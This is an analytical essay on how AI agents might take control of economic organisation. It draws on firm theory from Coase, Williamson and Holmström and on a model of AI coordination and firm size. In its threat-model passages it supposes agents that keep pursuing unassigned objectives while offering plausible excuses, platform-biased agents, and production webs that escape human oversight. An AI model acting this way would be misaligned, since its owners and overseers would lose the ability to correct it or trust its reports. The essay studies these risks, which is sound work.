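# How AI agents might come to control the organisation of economic activity through automated contracting and markets

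## What would it mean for AI agents to control how the economy is organised?

Any economy has to settle who makes what, who works with whom, and on what terms. Modern economies settle most of this through firms and markets. Inside a firm, people with authority direct resources, including other people's labour, by giving instructions. In a market, independent parties exchange goods, services and money at prices they agree on. Both rely on contracts, which are agreements that the parties can enforce, usually in court. A manufacturer, for example, will have a supply contract with its steel supplier and employment contracts with its machinists.

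People still make most of these decisions, with help from software that recommends products, trades shares and plans deliveries. AI agents could take over many more of them. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts in the world, for example by sending messages, signing contracts and making payments. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. The survey *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) includes an example from the technology executive Mustafa Suleyman, in which someone gives an agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The agent would have to find suppliers, bargain with them and win customers without coming back for instructions. Consumer products in 2026 do less. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) describes Amazon's Alexa for Shopping, which fills carts and makes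 routine purchases, and Meta's Muse, which researches products and buys them if the consumer approves.

Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no standard definition of "agent", even among the companies that build the systems. OpenAI's definition stresses that agents complete tasks independently for a user, while Anthropic's stresses that the language model directs its own process and tool use. The difference matters little here, since a program that negotiates a supply contract from start to finish would meet both definitions.

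### What there is to organise

The economist Ronald Coase gave the classic account of the distinction between firms and markets in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937). In a market, prices move resources from one use to another. If a material sells for more in one industry than in another, it flows there until the gap closes. Inside a firm, a worker changes departments because somebody orders him to. The employment contract makes this possible. In return for pay, the worker agrees to obey the employer's directions within certain limits. The contract states these limits but leaves out most of the tasks. Coase argued that people use this arrangement because dealing through markets has costs, which economists now call transaction costs.

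Coase did not think the line between firms and markets was sharp. A department store can assign floor space to its sections by order or make them bid for it. In the Lancashire cotton industry of his day, a weaver could rent power and space, get looms and yarn on credit, and so work in something like a factory without quite being an employee. People therefore choose where a firm's boundary lies, and they can change it.

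Simon (1991), in *Organizations and Markets*, argued that modern industrial societies would be better called "organizational economies" than "market economies", because so much of their activity takes place inside firms. *Some Ruminations from Mars on Organizations and Informal Jobs* (2020), on the economics blog Conversable Economist, reprints his thought experiment, in which a visitor from Mars approaches the Earth with a telescope that reveals social structures. Firms appear as solid green areas and market transactions as red lines between them. In these terms, organising economic activity means deciding where the green areas end, where the red lines run, and what happens inside the green areas.

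Controlling how the economy is organised means making five kinds of decision. For example, the sole owner of a firm with twenty employees, which makes brake levers and wheel hubs for bicycle manufacturers, has to decide what to make in the workshop and what to buy (she machines the levers but buys the springs). She also has to choose suppliers and customers, set terms such as price, delivery dates and who pays for a faulty batch, and assign work to people and machines. Finally, she has to allocate capital, for instance between a new lathe and a second product line, and her bank makes a similar decision about whether to lend to her. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), an essay on how people could lose influence without any single seizure of power, lists hiring, investment and the choice of suppliers among the decisions that businesses may increasingly hand to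 AI.

Someone outside a deal can also set its terms. In his Nobel lecture, *The Institutional Structure of Production*, Coase (1991) pointed out that stock and produce exchanges, which economists often cite as near-perfect markets, regulate in great detail what their members may trade, when they may trade and how they settle. Whoever writes these rules organises a large amount of trade without taking part in it.

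### Having the right to decide, and deciding

A person can hold the right to make a decision without being the one who makes it. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the recognised right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what gets decided. Formal authority comes from owning an asset or from a contract. In their corporate examples, shareholders have limited control over their board, top executives may dominate the board, and the executives often rubber-stamp what the divisions propose.

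A superior's right to decide gives her less actual control when she lacks information. She can always overrule a subordinate, but she will hold back if the subordinate knows much more than she does and wants roughly the same things. A superior with too much work learns too little about each proposal and approves many that do not suit her.

*Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies the idea to AI. A system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority even where managers still give final approval. If an agent cuts a list of four hundred spring makers to three, it has made most of the decision, even if the owner of the bicycle-parts firm chooses freely among those three.

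The analogy with employees is imperfect because Aghion and Tirole's subordinate has interests of his own, such as perks, a career or an easier job, and an AI agent need not have any. Hadfield and Koh argue instead that instructions, like contracts, cannot cover every circumstance, so an AI agent's designers cannot be sure what it is actually optimising. The owner's main risk is then that her purchasing agent pursues something slightly different from what she meant, and that she doesn't know enough to notice.

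### Four degrees of control

AI agents can gain four different degrees of control over a decision, and people who talk about "AI running companies" often don't specify which they mean.

At the first level, agents carry out decisions that people have made. The owner has picked an aluminium supplier, a monthly quantity and a maximum price. The agent places the order, pays the invoice and chases late deliveries. She keeps both kinds of authority.

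At the second degree, agents make decisions that people can reverse. The agent now picks the aluminium supplier itself, and a purchasing manager reads its reasons each afternoon and cancels the orders he dislikes. How much control this gives him depends on whether he can reverse decisions in practice. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) proposes a test for research teams that also applies to a workshop: human approval has substance only if the person can inspect the relevant evidence, ask for further checks and genuinely override the recommendation. Overriding must also not be too burdensome. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) compares two workplaces that receive identical recommendations from an AI system. In one, staff may question the recommendations and a manager decides whether to adopt them. In the other, they become default assignments, and employees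 must justify departing from them. The organisation's rules therefore give the system more authority in the second workplace.

The third degree begins when agents make decisions that people cannot in practice review. Suppose the firm's agents revise thousands of quotations a day, switch among dozens of suppliers, send hub production to a subcontractor and rearrange the shifts to match. The owner still has the formal authority to cancel anything, but she has lost most of her real authority. The orders depend on one another, nobody on the staff knows any longer what a hub costs to make, and cancelling one contract might stop a production line for reasons she would discover only afterwards.

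At the fourth degree, agents hold the assets or the legal right to decide. The firm's cash might sit in a smart contract, a program (usually on a blockchain) that holds assets and releases them when coded conditions are met. Here the condition would be an agent's instruction, and no person could change the code. Or the law might grant an agent legal personality, the capacity to own property and make contracts in its own name, and the lathes would belong to the agent. In that case the firm's owner would have no standing to object, however well she understood what was happening.

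These degrees apply to individual decisions rather than whole firms. One workshop might let agents buy screws unsupervised, review their choice of aluminium supplier, and leave all lending and hiring to people.

Control over how the economy is organised is different from autonomy. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, rank agents on a five-level scale by the user's role, which may be operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An approver who studies each request can still reverse decisions, but the paper raises the risk that approvers will click "yes" to everything without reviewing it. An observer may read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch, but if the agents do all of a firm's purchasing, pressing it stops the purchasing too. The scale leaves out asset ownership because it concerns how far developers have designed an agent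 to run without its user. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), a paper on supply chains, makes the same distinction in general terms. Authority determines which decisions an agent may make, and autonomy determines how independently it makes them. For example, an agent that reorders screws without asking anyone has plenty of autonomy but hardly any authority.

### Control by whom?

The owner of the workshop can lose control without her software gaining it. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and they stress the need to ask who has it and at what level. An owner whose agents choose every supplier, but who still earns the profit she aimed for, has given up control at the level of suppliers and kept it at the level of profit. The paper adds that disruption alone can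 make people lose control, even if no AI system takes it over. Control could therefore lie with AI systems, with the people who own or supply them, or with nobody.

To control how the economy is organised, AI systems would need goals of their own, at least in a functional sense. Chin and colleagues would treat an AI as holding control if its behaviour is sufficiently goal-directed, whether or not it is conscious. Hadfield and Koh, writing at the end of 2025, cite conflicting evidence on whether language models have stable goals. In one set of experiments, models behaved like the consistent utility-maximisers of economics textbooks, while another set challenged the idea that their preferences are stable. Good evidence of AI control would be a pattern of production or trade that follows an objective no owner, supplier or customer gave the system, and that persists when they try to change it.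 If a business owner told her agents to favour local firms and they kept ordering from abroad, with a plausible excuse each time, she would have a hint of AI control. She would also have to rule out a badly written instruction, which is a far more likely explanation.

Control may instead belong to an agent's owners or suppliers. An agent runs on a model that one company trained, and often acts on a platform that another operates. *Delegation Rights* (2026) models how the user, the agent's provider and the platform compete for residual control, which is the right to decide whatever their contracts leave open. If the platform holds that right, users and providers invest less, because it can shut the agent out after they have committed themselves. *The Next Paradigm Is User-Centric Agent, Not Platform-Centric Service* (2026) argues that the decisions that matter most are often ones the user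 never sees, such as which options the agent considers and which provider it picks by default. Small biases in these decisions can add up over a long task to a result that favours the platform, even when every step appears to help the user. Researchers could look for such bias by giving the same order to agents from several suppliers and checking whether each favours its maker's partners, or by checking whether purchases shift when a supplier changes its settings. Evidence of control by companies should be easier to get than evidence of control by AI, because companies leave records of their contracts, payments and emails.

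Control by nobody is the hardest of the three to picture. Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) imagines competing companies selling software that manages staff. Firms that decline to use it fall behind, and the most automated firms begin trading mainly with one another, in a "production web", faster than banks or regulators can follow. Eventually even their boards cannot tell whether the companies still serve people. Critch retells the story with engineers automated before managers, and again with banks that adapt instead of dropping out, and the ending is the same. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to unfold the same way whichever participants perform the steps. The story is a thought experiment, but it suggests looking for outcomes that no participant chose and that persist when any one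 participant is replaced.

One might object that this is true of every market. Coase quotes Sir Arthur Salter's remark that the normal economic system "works itself", under no central control, and most economists have counted that in its favour. Kulveit and colleagues reply that uncontrolled markets have so far had to respond to people because people did both the work and the buying. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of US output, and pay for labour has taken about 60 per cent for over a century. If AI did most of the work and made many of the buying decisions, markets would have less need to respond to people. I think this is right as far as it goes, and it raises the standard of proof. Showing that nobody is in control in the worrying sense requires evidence that owners, customers or governments tried to change the outcome and failed.

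Profit is a poor guide to which of these cases applies. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) studies markets where shopping agents tend to favour products that appear early in a list, and the sellers who bid most get the early places. The platform gains from the agents' bias even if it doesn't know the bias exists.

### Three routes

AI agents could gain control inside firms that people still own, as managers hand over one decision after another, each for a reason that makes sense on its own. They could gain control of markets if they search, rank, price and bargain for millions of people and firms, and come to determine which sellers reach which buyers and at what price. They could also run businesses with no human in charge, if they came to hold assets and trade on their own account.

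These possibilities are not forecasts, and some are more plausible than others. Delegation only requires firms to do more of what they already do, whereas a business with no human in charge requires a change in the law or some technical substitute for it. Writers on the subject also disagree about how much choice people still have. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) expects competition to make replacing human managers look inevitable, since a firm that refused would lose to one that did not. Feng and colleagues regard an agent's autonomy as a design decision that developers can make separately from its capability. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a legal entity for AI agents called the A-corp, considers the objection that such entities might come to control much of the economy. It replies in part that without them the returns may well go to the few companies that own the technology,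 and that people will in any case keep the power to vote and regulate. Much of this disagreement depends on whether a firm that pays people to check its agents can survive competition from one that does not.

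## Why do firms exist, and which of the reasons would AI agents weaken?

Economists have given several reasons why people produce things inside firms instead of buying everything from one another. Using markets takes time and money. After a supplier buys equipment that suits only one customer, that customer can demand better terms. Contracts don't cover every situation, so someone needs the right to decide what happens when they don't. People who work as a team may slack unless someone supervises them. AI agents could make markets much cheaper to use, but they do far less to solve the problems caused by investments that suit only one customer and by incomplete contracts. They could also make supervision cheaper, but that would help firms as well as markets.

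### The cost of using the market

Coase argued that firms exist because using markets is costly, and he identified several of the costs. A buyer has to find out the relevant prices, and specialists who sell this information can reduce that cost but not eliminate it. She and the seller must then negotiate a separate contract for each exchange. A firm replaces many of these contracts with one employment contract.

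Long-term contracts are also hard to write in detail, because the further ahead a buyer looks, the less she knows about what she will want. The contract therefore leaves her to decide the details later, as an employment contract does. Once she directs the work in this way, the relationship may amount to a firm. Coase thought this mattered more for labour than for goods, because a buyer of goods can usually specify the main points in advance.

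Coase also explained why one giant firm does not produce everything. As a firm grows, organising each extra transaction costs more, and the entrepreneur makes more mistakes about where to use people and machines, especially when the work is varied, spread over many places or affected by changing prices. A firm therefore tends to grow until handling one more transaction internally costs as much as leaving it to the market or to another firm.

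AI agents can reduce the costs of discovering prices and negotiating. An agent can ask two hundred spring makers for quotations overnight and draft a contract for each order. Agents also make open-ended contracts less necessary. If a new contract costs almost nothing, the owner of the bicycle-parts firm can wait until she knows what she needs and then buy it, instead of keeping someone on the payroll to await instructions. This suits translation or routine machining better than work for which the supplier has to prepare specially. Agents don't affect some of Coase's reasons. For example, he pointed out that a sales tax falls on market transactions but not on the same transactions inside a firm, which encourages firms to grow.

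Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) apply this reasoning to AI agents in *The Coasean Singularity?*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, revised in 2026. They argue that agents could learn prices, negotiate, write contracts and check compliance at very low marginal cost. Agents could also bargain for longer than people, who run short of time and patience, because an agent mainly needs computing power. An agent could start negotiating in January 2026 for a summer 2027 rental and keep many negotiations going at once.

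How far the costs fall depends on how well people can tell an agent what they want. Shahidi and colleagues compare selling a house with buying one. The seller cares mostly about price and speed, but the buyer may also care about the commute, the schools, the layout and many other things, and small errors in describing these preferences can add up. By the same reasoning, an agent should find it easier to buy standard screws than to hire a designer.

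Agents also create new transaction costs. Shahidi and colleagues cite research by Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton, in which algorithmic help with writing led to more job seekers being hired. But if every applicant can produce a tailored letter with almost no effort, employers receive far more applications and have more trouble choosing among them, a problem economists call congestion.

Sellers may respond to shopping agents by obscuring their prices in more sophisticated ways. The internet also made prices easy to compare, but price differences between sellers largely persisted, contrary to what many economists expected.

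Verification is another new cost. One person could run thousands of agents under false identities, so platforms will need a way to check who is behind each one, such as a log-in, a digital identity document or an iris scan. Websites also have to handle the extra traffic from agents. Cloudflare, a company that helps websites manage traffic, has introduced a feature that lets sites charge automated visitors.

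Shahidi and colleagues leave open whether people will be better off overall, who will receive the gains, and whether successful agent providers will need to build their own underlying models. They expect significant shifts in what firms make themselves and what they buy from others, but don't say in which direction.

The economist David Rothschild's published comment on the paper, *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good place*, focuses more on what happens once firms redesign their work around agents. He divides the change into three stages: agents first help with tasks in existing routines, then people shift their time to other tasks within those routines, and finally firms rebuild the routines from scratch. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to catch on first in markets such as housing and jobs, where the stakes are high and people already hire intermediaries.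 Rothschild finds this convincing for the early stages, but thinks the later gains may come from vast numbers of deals too small for a person to spend time on, such as buying content for less than a cent. In Simon's picture of green firms and red market lines, these deals would add red lines without shrinking the green areas.

Rothschild also points out that companies can keep transaction costs high on purpose. Agents talking to one another in ordinary language could in theory bring the cost of communication close to zero. A large platform can prevent this by blocking outside agents, which makes it expensive for customers to leave. How far transaction costs fall therefore depends on business decisions as well as technology.

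He also complains that researchers often compare agents with an almost all-knowing ideal, when they should compare them with the people the agents would assist or replace. The human comparison is clearly the right one for Coase's purposes. An agent that sometimes picks a poor supplier still lowers the cost of using the market if the purchasing clerk it replaces chose badly more often or cost more.

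### Making a part or buying it

Suppose the bicycle-parts firm needs a batch of pivot bolts. An outside supplier charges $100, and finding the supplier, agreeing terms, checking the bolts and enforcing the deal cost another $15. Buying therefore costs $115 in total, so the firm makes the batch itself for $108.

Suppose agents cut the transaction cost from $15 to $3. Buying the batch would then cost $103, so the firm would close its bolt line and buy. But agents can also schedule the machines, order the steel and catch faulty bolts early. If that brings the cost of making the batch down to $101, the firm should make the bolts itself.

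In general, the firm buys when the supplier's price plus the transaction cost is less than the cost of making the part. In this example, making the part starts out $7 cheaper. If the supplier's price stays the same, the firm switches to buying only if agents save over $7 more on transactions than they save in the workshop. But if the supplier also uses agents and lowers its price to $93, buying costs $96 and is again cheaper than making the part.

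Coase saw the same problem with the telephone. In his main text he wrote that it would tend to make firms larger, because it made organising people over a distance cheaper. In a footnote he added that most inventions also change the cost of using markets, and that if the telephone reduced this cost more, it would make firms smaller. Oliver Williamson, who turned Coase's idea into a research programme, argued in his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics* (2009), that high transaction costs explain nothing unless they differ between markets and firms. How cheaper contracting would move a firm's boundary therefore depends on what else agents make cheaper, and by how much.

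### Specialised investment and hold-up

The bolt example assumes that one supplier is as good as another. Williamson (1979), in *Transaction-Cost Economics*, asked what happens when this stops being true. Many firms may compete for a contract at first, but the winner may then buy special machinery or train its staff for that one customer. After that, the supplier cannot easily sell to anyone else and the customer cannot easily replace it, so each has monopoly power over the other.

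Williamson combined this with the assumptions that people cannot foresee everything, which leaves complex contracts incomplete, and that some people are opportunistic. By this he meant that they pursue their own interest with guile, and it is hard to tell in advance who will. Opportunism gives each party a reason to exploit the gaps in a contract, so they cannot simply rely on a promise to "behave responsibly" when something unexpected comes up. Markets therefore work well for standard goods, but bringing production inside a firm becomes more attractive as the investment it requires becomes more specialised.

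Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, give a numerical example of the danger. A publisher rents a printing press for $5,500 a day, which just covers the owner's costs. The next-best customer would pay $3,500. Once the press is installed, the publisher can demand that the daily rent be cut by almost $2,000, and the owner will still earn more by accepting than by switching to the other customer. Klein and colleagues used this to explain why newspapers generally owned their presses while book publishers generally did not. Newspapers need a press nearby that can print immediately, whereas book publishers can wait for a printer anywhere in the country.

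Economists call this tactic hold-up, and the prospect of it can stop a worthwhile investment. Suppose the bicycle-parts firm wants a new cast hub, and a foundry must first spend $100,000 on a mould that fits no other product. The hubs would be worth $160,000 more to the firm than the foundry's other costs of casting them, so the two would gain $60,000 between them. But suppose they settle the price only after the foundry has made the mould. The foundry has already spent the $100,000, and neither side has anyone else to deal with, so they bargain over the full $160,000. If they split it equally, the foundry gets $80,000. It foresees a loss of $20,000 and refuses to make the mould.

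If human negotiators would have spent $10,000 on meetings and lawyers, each side would have ended up with $75,000. AI agents that avoid this expense would raise the foundry's share to $80,000, but it would still lose $20,000 on the mould. Bargaining in one second instead of six weeks can't help much, because the foundry bargains after it has paid for the mould.

Even if the two sides fix the price in advance, either can later threaten to break the agreement. Suppose the firm promises $130,000 on top of the foundry's other costs, so that each side gains $30,000. Once the mould exists, the firm could plead poor sales and offer only $80,000, and the foundry might accept rather than spend a year in court. The foundry could also threaten to delay a delivery in spring, when bicycle makers most need hubs. Klein and colleagues observe that such threats can work even when a contract is clearly enforceable,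 because delay is so expensive. They distinguish the cost of reaching an agreement from the cost of enforcing it. Fast bargaining lowers only the first, although software that carries out a contract automatically might help with enforcement where it can detect whether each side has done what it promised.

Agents could still reduce the problem in other ways. They could draft contracts that cover many more circumstances, or help a foundry adapt a mould for a second customer, which would make the investment less specialised. They could also record what a supplier's staff know, so that a replacement could learn it faster, though some skills are hard to record. Williamson gives an example from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who saw a new machine for blowing light bulbs fail in Hungary for a year. An identical machine was working in Germany, where the operators had know-how that the Hungarian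 operators lacked.

Replacing people with AI agents could even make opportunism worse. Williamson noted that the people who deal with a trading partner day to day may refuse to help their employer exploit the letter of a contract, which restrains the whole organisation. A purchasing manager who has known the foundry's director for ten years might balk at the $80,000 offer, but an AI agent doing the same job might not unless someone had designed it to.

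### Ownership and the right to decide

The foundry's manager will still be self-interested after a takeover, so it is not obvious why making the supplier part of the firm should stop hold-up. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, thought earlier theories had not explained this, and offered an explanation based on assets. A contract can list specific rights, such as a publisher's right to ten thousand copies of a book. If it doesn't mention a second print run, whoever owns the press decides whether to print one. Owning an asset means holding these residual control rights, which cover whatever the contract leaves out.

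Their model is useful for thinking about AI because it already assumes perfect bargaining. Managers invest first. Circumstances then become clear, both sides have the same information, and they renegotiate at no cost, so they always agree on an efficient way to produce. They still invest the wrong amounts at the start, because each side invests according to the share it expects from the later bargain, and ownership determines that share. Even ideal AI agents could not bargain better than the managers in the model, so better bargaining alone would not correct the investments.

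In the foundry example, the bicycle-parts firm could buy the mould and lend it to the foundry. If other foundries could use the mould, the firm's owner could threaten to move it. She would then keep most of the $160,000, so she would be willing to spend the $100,000. But the foundry's engineers would have less reason to improve a mould that she could take away. Grossman and Hart argue that every transfer of ownership strengthens one side's incentive to invest and weakens the other's, so merging two firms can do harm.

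AI agents could weaken this explanation by undermining a different assumption. Grossman and Hart suppose that the parties cannot write the investments into the contract, because these are too complex to describe or because no court could verify them. An agent with access to invoices and machine data might confirm that the foundry had spent $100,000, and the firm could then agree to reimburse it. Proving to a court how much care the engineers had put into the design would be much harder. Ownership would matter less if agents could describe and verify more of these investments, but faster bargaining would make little difference.

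*Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) extended the theory to employees and defined ownership solely as the power to exclude others from an asset. An employer can dismiss one machinist and keep the rest, whereas a customer who dislikes that machinist's work can only stop dealing with the whole workshop. Workers who will need the machines in future therefore have a reason to please whoever owns them.

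They illustrate this with a chef, a skipper and a tycoon on a luxury yacht. At a cost equivalent to $100, the chef can learn a cuisine that is worth $240 to the tycoon and useless on any other boat. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef will later need both the skipper's and the tycoon's agreement. An equal three-way split would give him only $80, so he doesn't learn the cuisine. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the skipper can be replaced, so the chef needs only the tycoon's agreement. An equal split then gives him $120, so he learns it.

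The same logic applies to investments in AI agents. Suppose the bicycle-parts firm spends two years teaching a purchasing agent which suppliers deliver late and which of its own customers will tolerate a delay. If the agent's provider owns the system and its stored records, it can exclude the firm from both, leaving the firm in the same position as the chef when the skipper owns the yacht. The firm may then teach the agent less than it should, or insist on owning the system. *Delegation Rights* reaches a similar result for platforms that can shut agents out. AI could give firms a new reason to own assets even as it reduces their need to employ people.

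### Supervising a team

In *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization* (1972), Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz explained firms as a way to limit slacking in teams. When two men lift heavy cargo into a truck together, the total weight loaded doesn't show how hard each man worked, so each is tempted to slack. The team can appoint someone to monitor the work, but the monitor may slack too. Their solution was to let the monitor keep whatever is left after paying everyone else, and to give him the right to hire and dismiss members of the team. This explanation doesn't rely on specialised assets. Nor does it rely on employers having special authority, since Alchian and Demsetz thought telling a secretary to type a letter was much like telling a grocer which tuna to hand over.

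Bengt Holmström asked whether a team could solve the problem through its pay scheme alone. *Moral hazard in teams* (Border 2004), a set of notes on Holmström's proof, describes the task as designing pay for people who can observe the team's total output but not one another's effort. For example, two workers might each be able to make an effort that costs him $6 and adds $10 to output. Both should work, but if they share output equally, each gets only $5 from his own effort, so neither does. Giving one of them 70 per cent gets him to work but leaves the other with even less reason to.

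In general, a team produces output *y* and worker *i* receives pay *sᵢ(y)*. For each worker to take full account of what his effort produces, his pay must rise by a dollar when output rises by a dollar, so *sᵢ′(y)* = 1. But if the workers share out exactly what they produce, their total pay must rise by one dollar. With two or more workers, these conditions cannot both hold.

*Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), Holmström's original paper, avoids this problem by adding an outsider. In the example, each worker would get $10 if output reached $20. If it fell short, the workers would get nothing and the outsider would keep whatever they had produced. Slacking would then cost a worker his whole $10, so each will work as long as he expects the other to. The outsider must have a claim on the output but doesn't need to watch the workers.

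AI agents make it much cheaper to monitor work. They can read every machine log and inspection report to estimate what each person contributed. If the estimates are good, separate contractors could work together without a common employer, each paid for their own part. But a firm can use the same records to supervise its staff, so the effect on how much work firms keep in-house is again unclear.

Some parts of a job are also easier to measure than others. *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (Holmström, 2016) describes its author's move from narrow models of performance pay to a broader view, in which employees have several tasks and firms rely heavily on incentives other than money. If an AI agent can count the hubs a machinist makes per hour but cannot judge how well he looks after the lathe, paying him by the hub encourages him to neglect the lathe. A fixed salary and a manager's judgement,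 both typical of employment, may work better.

When AI agents do the work, laziness matters less, and the monitor's main job is to check that the agents are pursuing the right goal. Competition among agents can't replace this checking. *Moral Hazard in Teams* proves that competition between workers is valuable only for the information it yields, and ten copies of one model that share a blind spot will yield little. An agent without assets of its own also can't replace the owner, who gains when a team does well and loses when it does badly. Unless the law lets agents own property, someone with money at stake still has to fill that role.

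### The theories side by side

| Theory | Why firms exist | What AI agents weaken | What they leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coase | Finding prices and making separate contracts is costly | Search, negotiation and drafting costs | Taxes on market transactions; new costs from congestion, obscured prices and verification |
| Williamson; Klein and colleagues | Specialised investments expose each side to opportunism | Some gaps in contracts; some of the specialisation itself | Hold-up after the money is spent; skills that nobody can write down |
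| Alchian and Demsetz | Someone must monitor joint work and profit from doing it well | The cost of measuring each person's contribution | Work that is hard to measure; the need for someone with money at stake |
| Holmström | Sharing out all the output leaves each worker with too little incentive | The problem itself, where agents can measure individual contributions | The need for an outside claimant where only total output is visible |
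| Grossman and Hart | Owners decide whatever the contract leaves out, which affects who invests | The difficulty of describing and verifying investments | Distorted investment, even with instant and costless bargaining |
| Hart and Moore | Owners can exclude people from assets they need | Dependence on particular workers, where agents can replace them | The power to exclude, which now extends to the agents and their records |

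## Would AI agents break firms up or make them larger?

AI agents could cut costs both in markets and inside firms, so economists disagree about how they will affect firm size. Some expect production to split up among many small, specialised firms that hire one another by contract. Others expect a few enormous firms made up mainly of copies of an AI system. The outcome depends largely on how well agents work together. By late 2026 they were far better at individual tasks than at teamwork, which favours small firms, but better teamwork could favour giant ones. Even if small firms prevail, they might all depend on the same few companies to connect them.

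### Competence and coordination

*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) models the question by separating two abilities. Competence is skill at tasks such as coding or writing. Coordination is the ability to work with others, which includes communicating clearly and pursuing the same goal. Greater competence raises output per worker by the same proportion in a firm of any size. Coordination determines how output per worker changes as the firm grows.

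Their example has fourteen people. Six coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and six writers score the reverse. Two coordinators score 1 at both, but they score 0.97 for coordination, against 0.75 for everyone else. A firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its average coding and writing skills, so a low average in either keeps its competence low. A coder working alone has a competence of 1.8, while a team with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 at each skill and so has a competence of 5.

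For a firm of *m* workers with competence *L* and average coordination *y*, the formula is:

output per worker = *L* × exp[*φm*/(1 + *m*)] × (1 + *m*)^(*y* − 1)

The exponential term represents the gains from dividing up the work, which come quickly at first and then level off. The number *φ*, which Imas and colleagues set at 7/4, determines how large these gains are. The last term represents what workers lose to meetings, misunderstandings and conflicting goals, and as long as *y* is below 1 it shrinks as the firm grows. Output per worker peaks where one more worker adds as much through the division of labour as he costs in coordination. That happens when *φ*/(1 + *m*) = 1 − *y*, so the best size is:

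*m*\* = *φ*/(1 − *y*) − 1

Under this formula, firms whose workers coordinate equally well have the same best size, however competent those workers are. The best size is 6 workers when coordination is 0.75, 16.5 when it is 0.90, and about 57 when it is 0.97. When coordination is above 1 there is no best size, because every additional worker makes the firm more productive per head.

Small improvements in coordination matter much more when it is already close to 1. Raising coordination from 0.75 to 0.77 adds less than one worker to the best firm size, while raising it from 0.97 to 0.99 adds about 117. AI could therefore improve for years without changing firms much, and then an improvement that barely shows up on standard tests could lead the economy to reorganise.

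Before AI arrives, the fourteen people form two firms of seven, each with one coordinator. Each firm makes 91 units and sells them at 0.30 each. All the revenue goes to the staff, with each specialist earning 4.15 and the coordinator 2.41. The coordinator would earn 0.70 on her own, so most of her pay comes from making other people more productive.

Imas and colleagues give three reasons why human coordination stays below 1. People have limited attention, cannot put everything they know into words, and have their own careers to consider. Copies of an AI model might escape all three limits because they share the same training, can hand over complete records of their work, and can pursue a common objective.

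### Four kinds of AI system

Imas and colleagues then let firms rent any number of AI copies at a cost of 1 each. Firms can sell in a deep market, where buyers will take any quantity at a price of 0.30, or in a niche market, where the price falls to zero once supply reaches 200 units. The results depend on which of the AI system's abilities have improved.

| AI system | AI-only firms | People |
|---|---|---|
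| Matches the average person in competence and coordination | About seven copies each, in both markets | All keep their jobs; specialists' pay falls from 4.15 to 2.90 and coordinators' from 2.41 to 1.30 |
| Beats everyone at both tasks, with coordination unchanged | Still about seven copies each | Specialists earn 0.39 in the niche market; coordinators earn 0.48 working with AI in the deep market |
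| Has coordination above 1, with task skills unchanged | One giant firm supplies the deep market | Specialists keep their jobs in the niche market; some coordinators lose theirs |
| Beats everyone at both tasks and has coordination above 1 | One giant firm supplies the deep market, and other AI firms join the niche market | Specialists keep their jobs in the niche market; coordinators lose theirs |

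In the first case, people lose pay even though each still produces far more than a copy of the AI. A human firm makes 13 units per member, while an AI firm makes about 5 per copy. But anyone can rent more copies, and the extra output lowers the price from 0.30 to about 0.20, so the human firms earn less for the same output.

Coordinators gain relative to specialists in the second case because the AI is now excellent at coding and writing but still needs help to work in groups. They lose this advantage when the AI coordinates well. Specialists still find work in the fourth case because they cost little relative to what they produce. However, Imas and colleagues examine only AI that has just passed the threshold, and leave open what happens as it improves further.

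Both predictions about firm size could come true, one after the other. Firms may shrink at first, as one manager with AI agents does what used to take a team. They would then become enormous if AI coordination passed 1. The giant firm might later shrink again, because better-coordinated AI copies would each produce more, so it would need fewer of them to supply all its customers.

Growth can also lead to further growth if AI coordinates better than people. A larger firm then has more reason to replace people with AI, which improves its average coordination and so increases its best size again. While people remain the better coordinators, replacing them can have the opposite effect and slow the firm's growth.

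### Gradual and sudden job losses

To study how fast people might lose their jobs, Imas and colleagues raise what a person can earn outside these firms from 0.25 to 1, the same as the cost of an AI copy. They then improve the AI along two paths.

On one path, people and AI work in the same firm. AI coordination stays at 0.96 while both of the AI's task skills rise from 3 to 3.4. The firm gradually cuts its specialists from 4.58 to none (the model allows fractions of a worker). The last specialists leave when the AI's skills reach about 3.30.

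On the other path, people work in firms of their own. The AI's task skills stay at 4 and its coordination rises from 0.80. All twelve specialists keep their jobs until coordination reaches about 0.85, when they all lose them at once. At that point an AI firm of about eleven copies makes 13.7 units per copy, almost the same as a balanced team of six people makes per person, so once the AI does slightly better, every human firm becomes too expensive.

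The AI in this example is worse at coding than any coder and worse at writing than any writer, and its firms are small. People could therefore lose control of production in an industry even if no giant firm appears. Employment tends to fall gradually where people and AI have complementary skills and so share firms. It can fall suddenly where the more productive of the two also coordinates better, because firms then do best with only people or only AI.

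### What the giant firm depends on

Imas and colleagues stress that their scenarios are not forecasts. The giant firm needs a market big enough to buy everything it can make, and small human firms can survive in limited markets. The equation was also chosen for convenience. The paper proves its general results under broader assumptions, but the best sizes of 6, 16.5 and 57 apply only to this formula.

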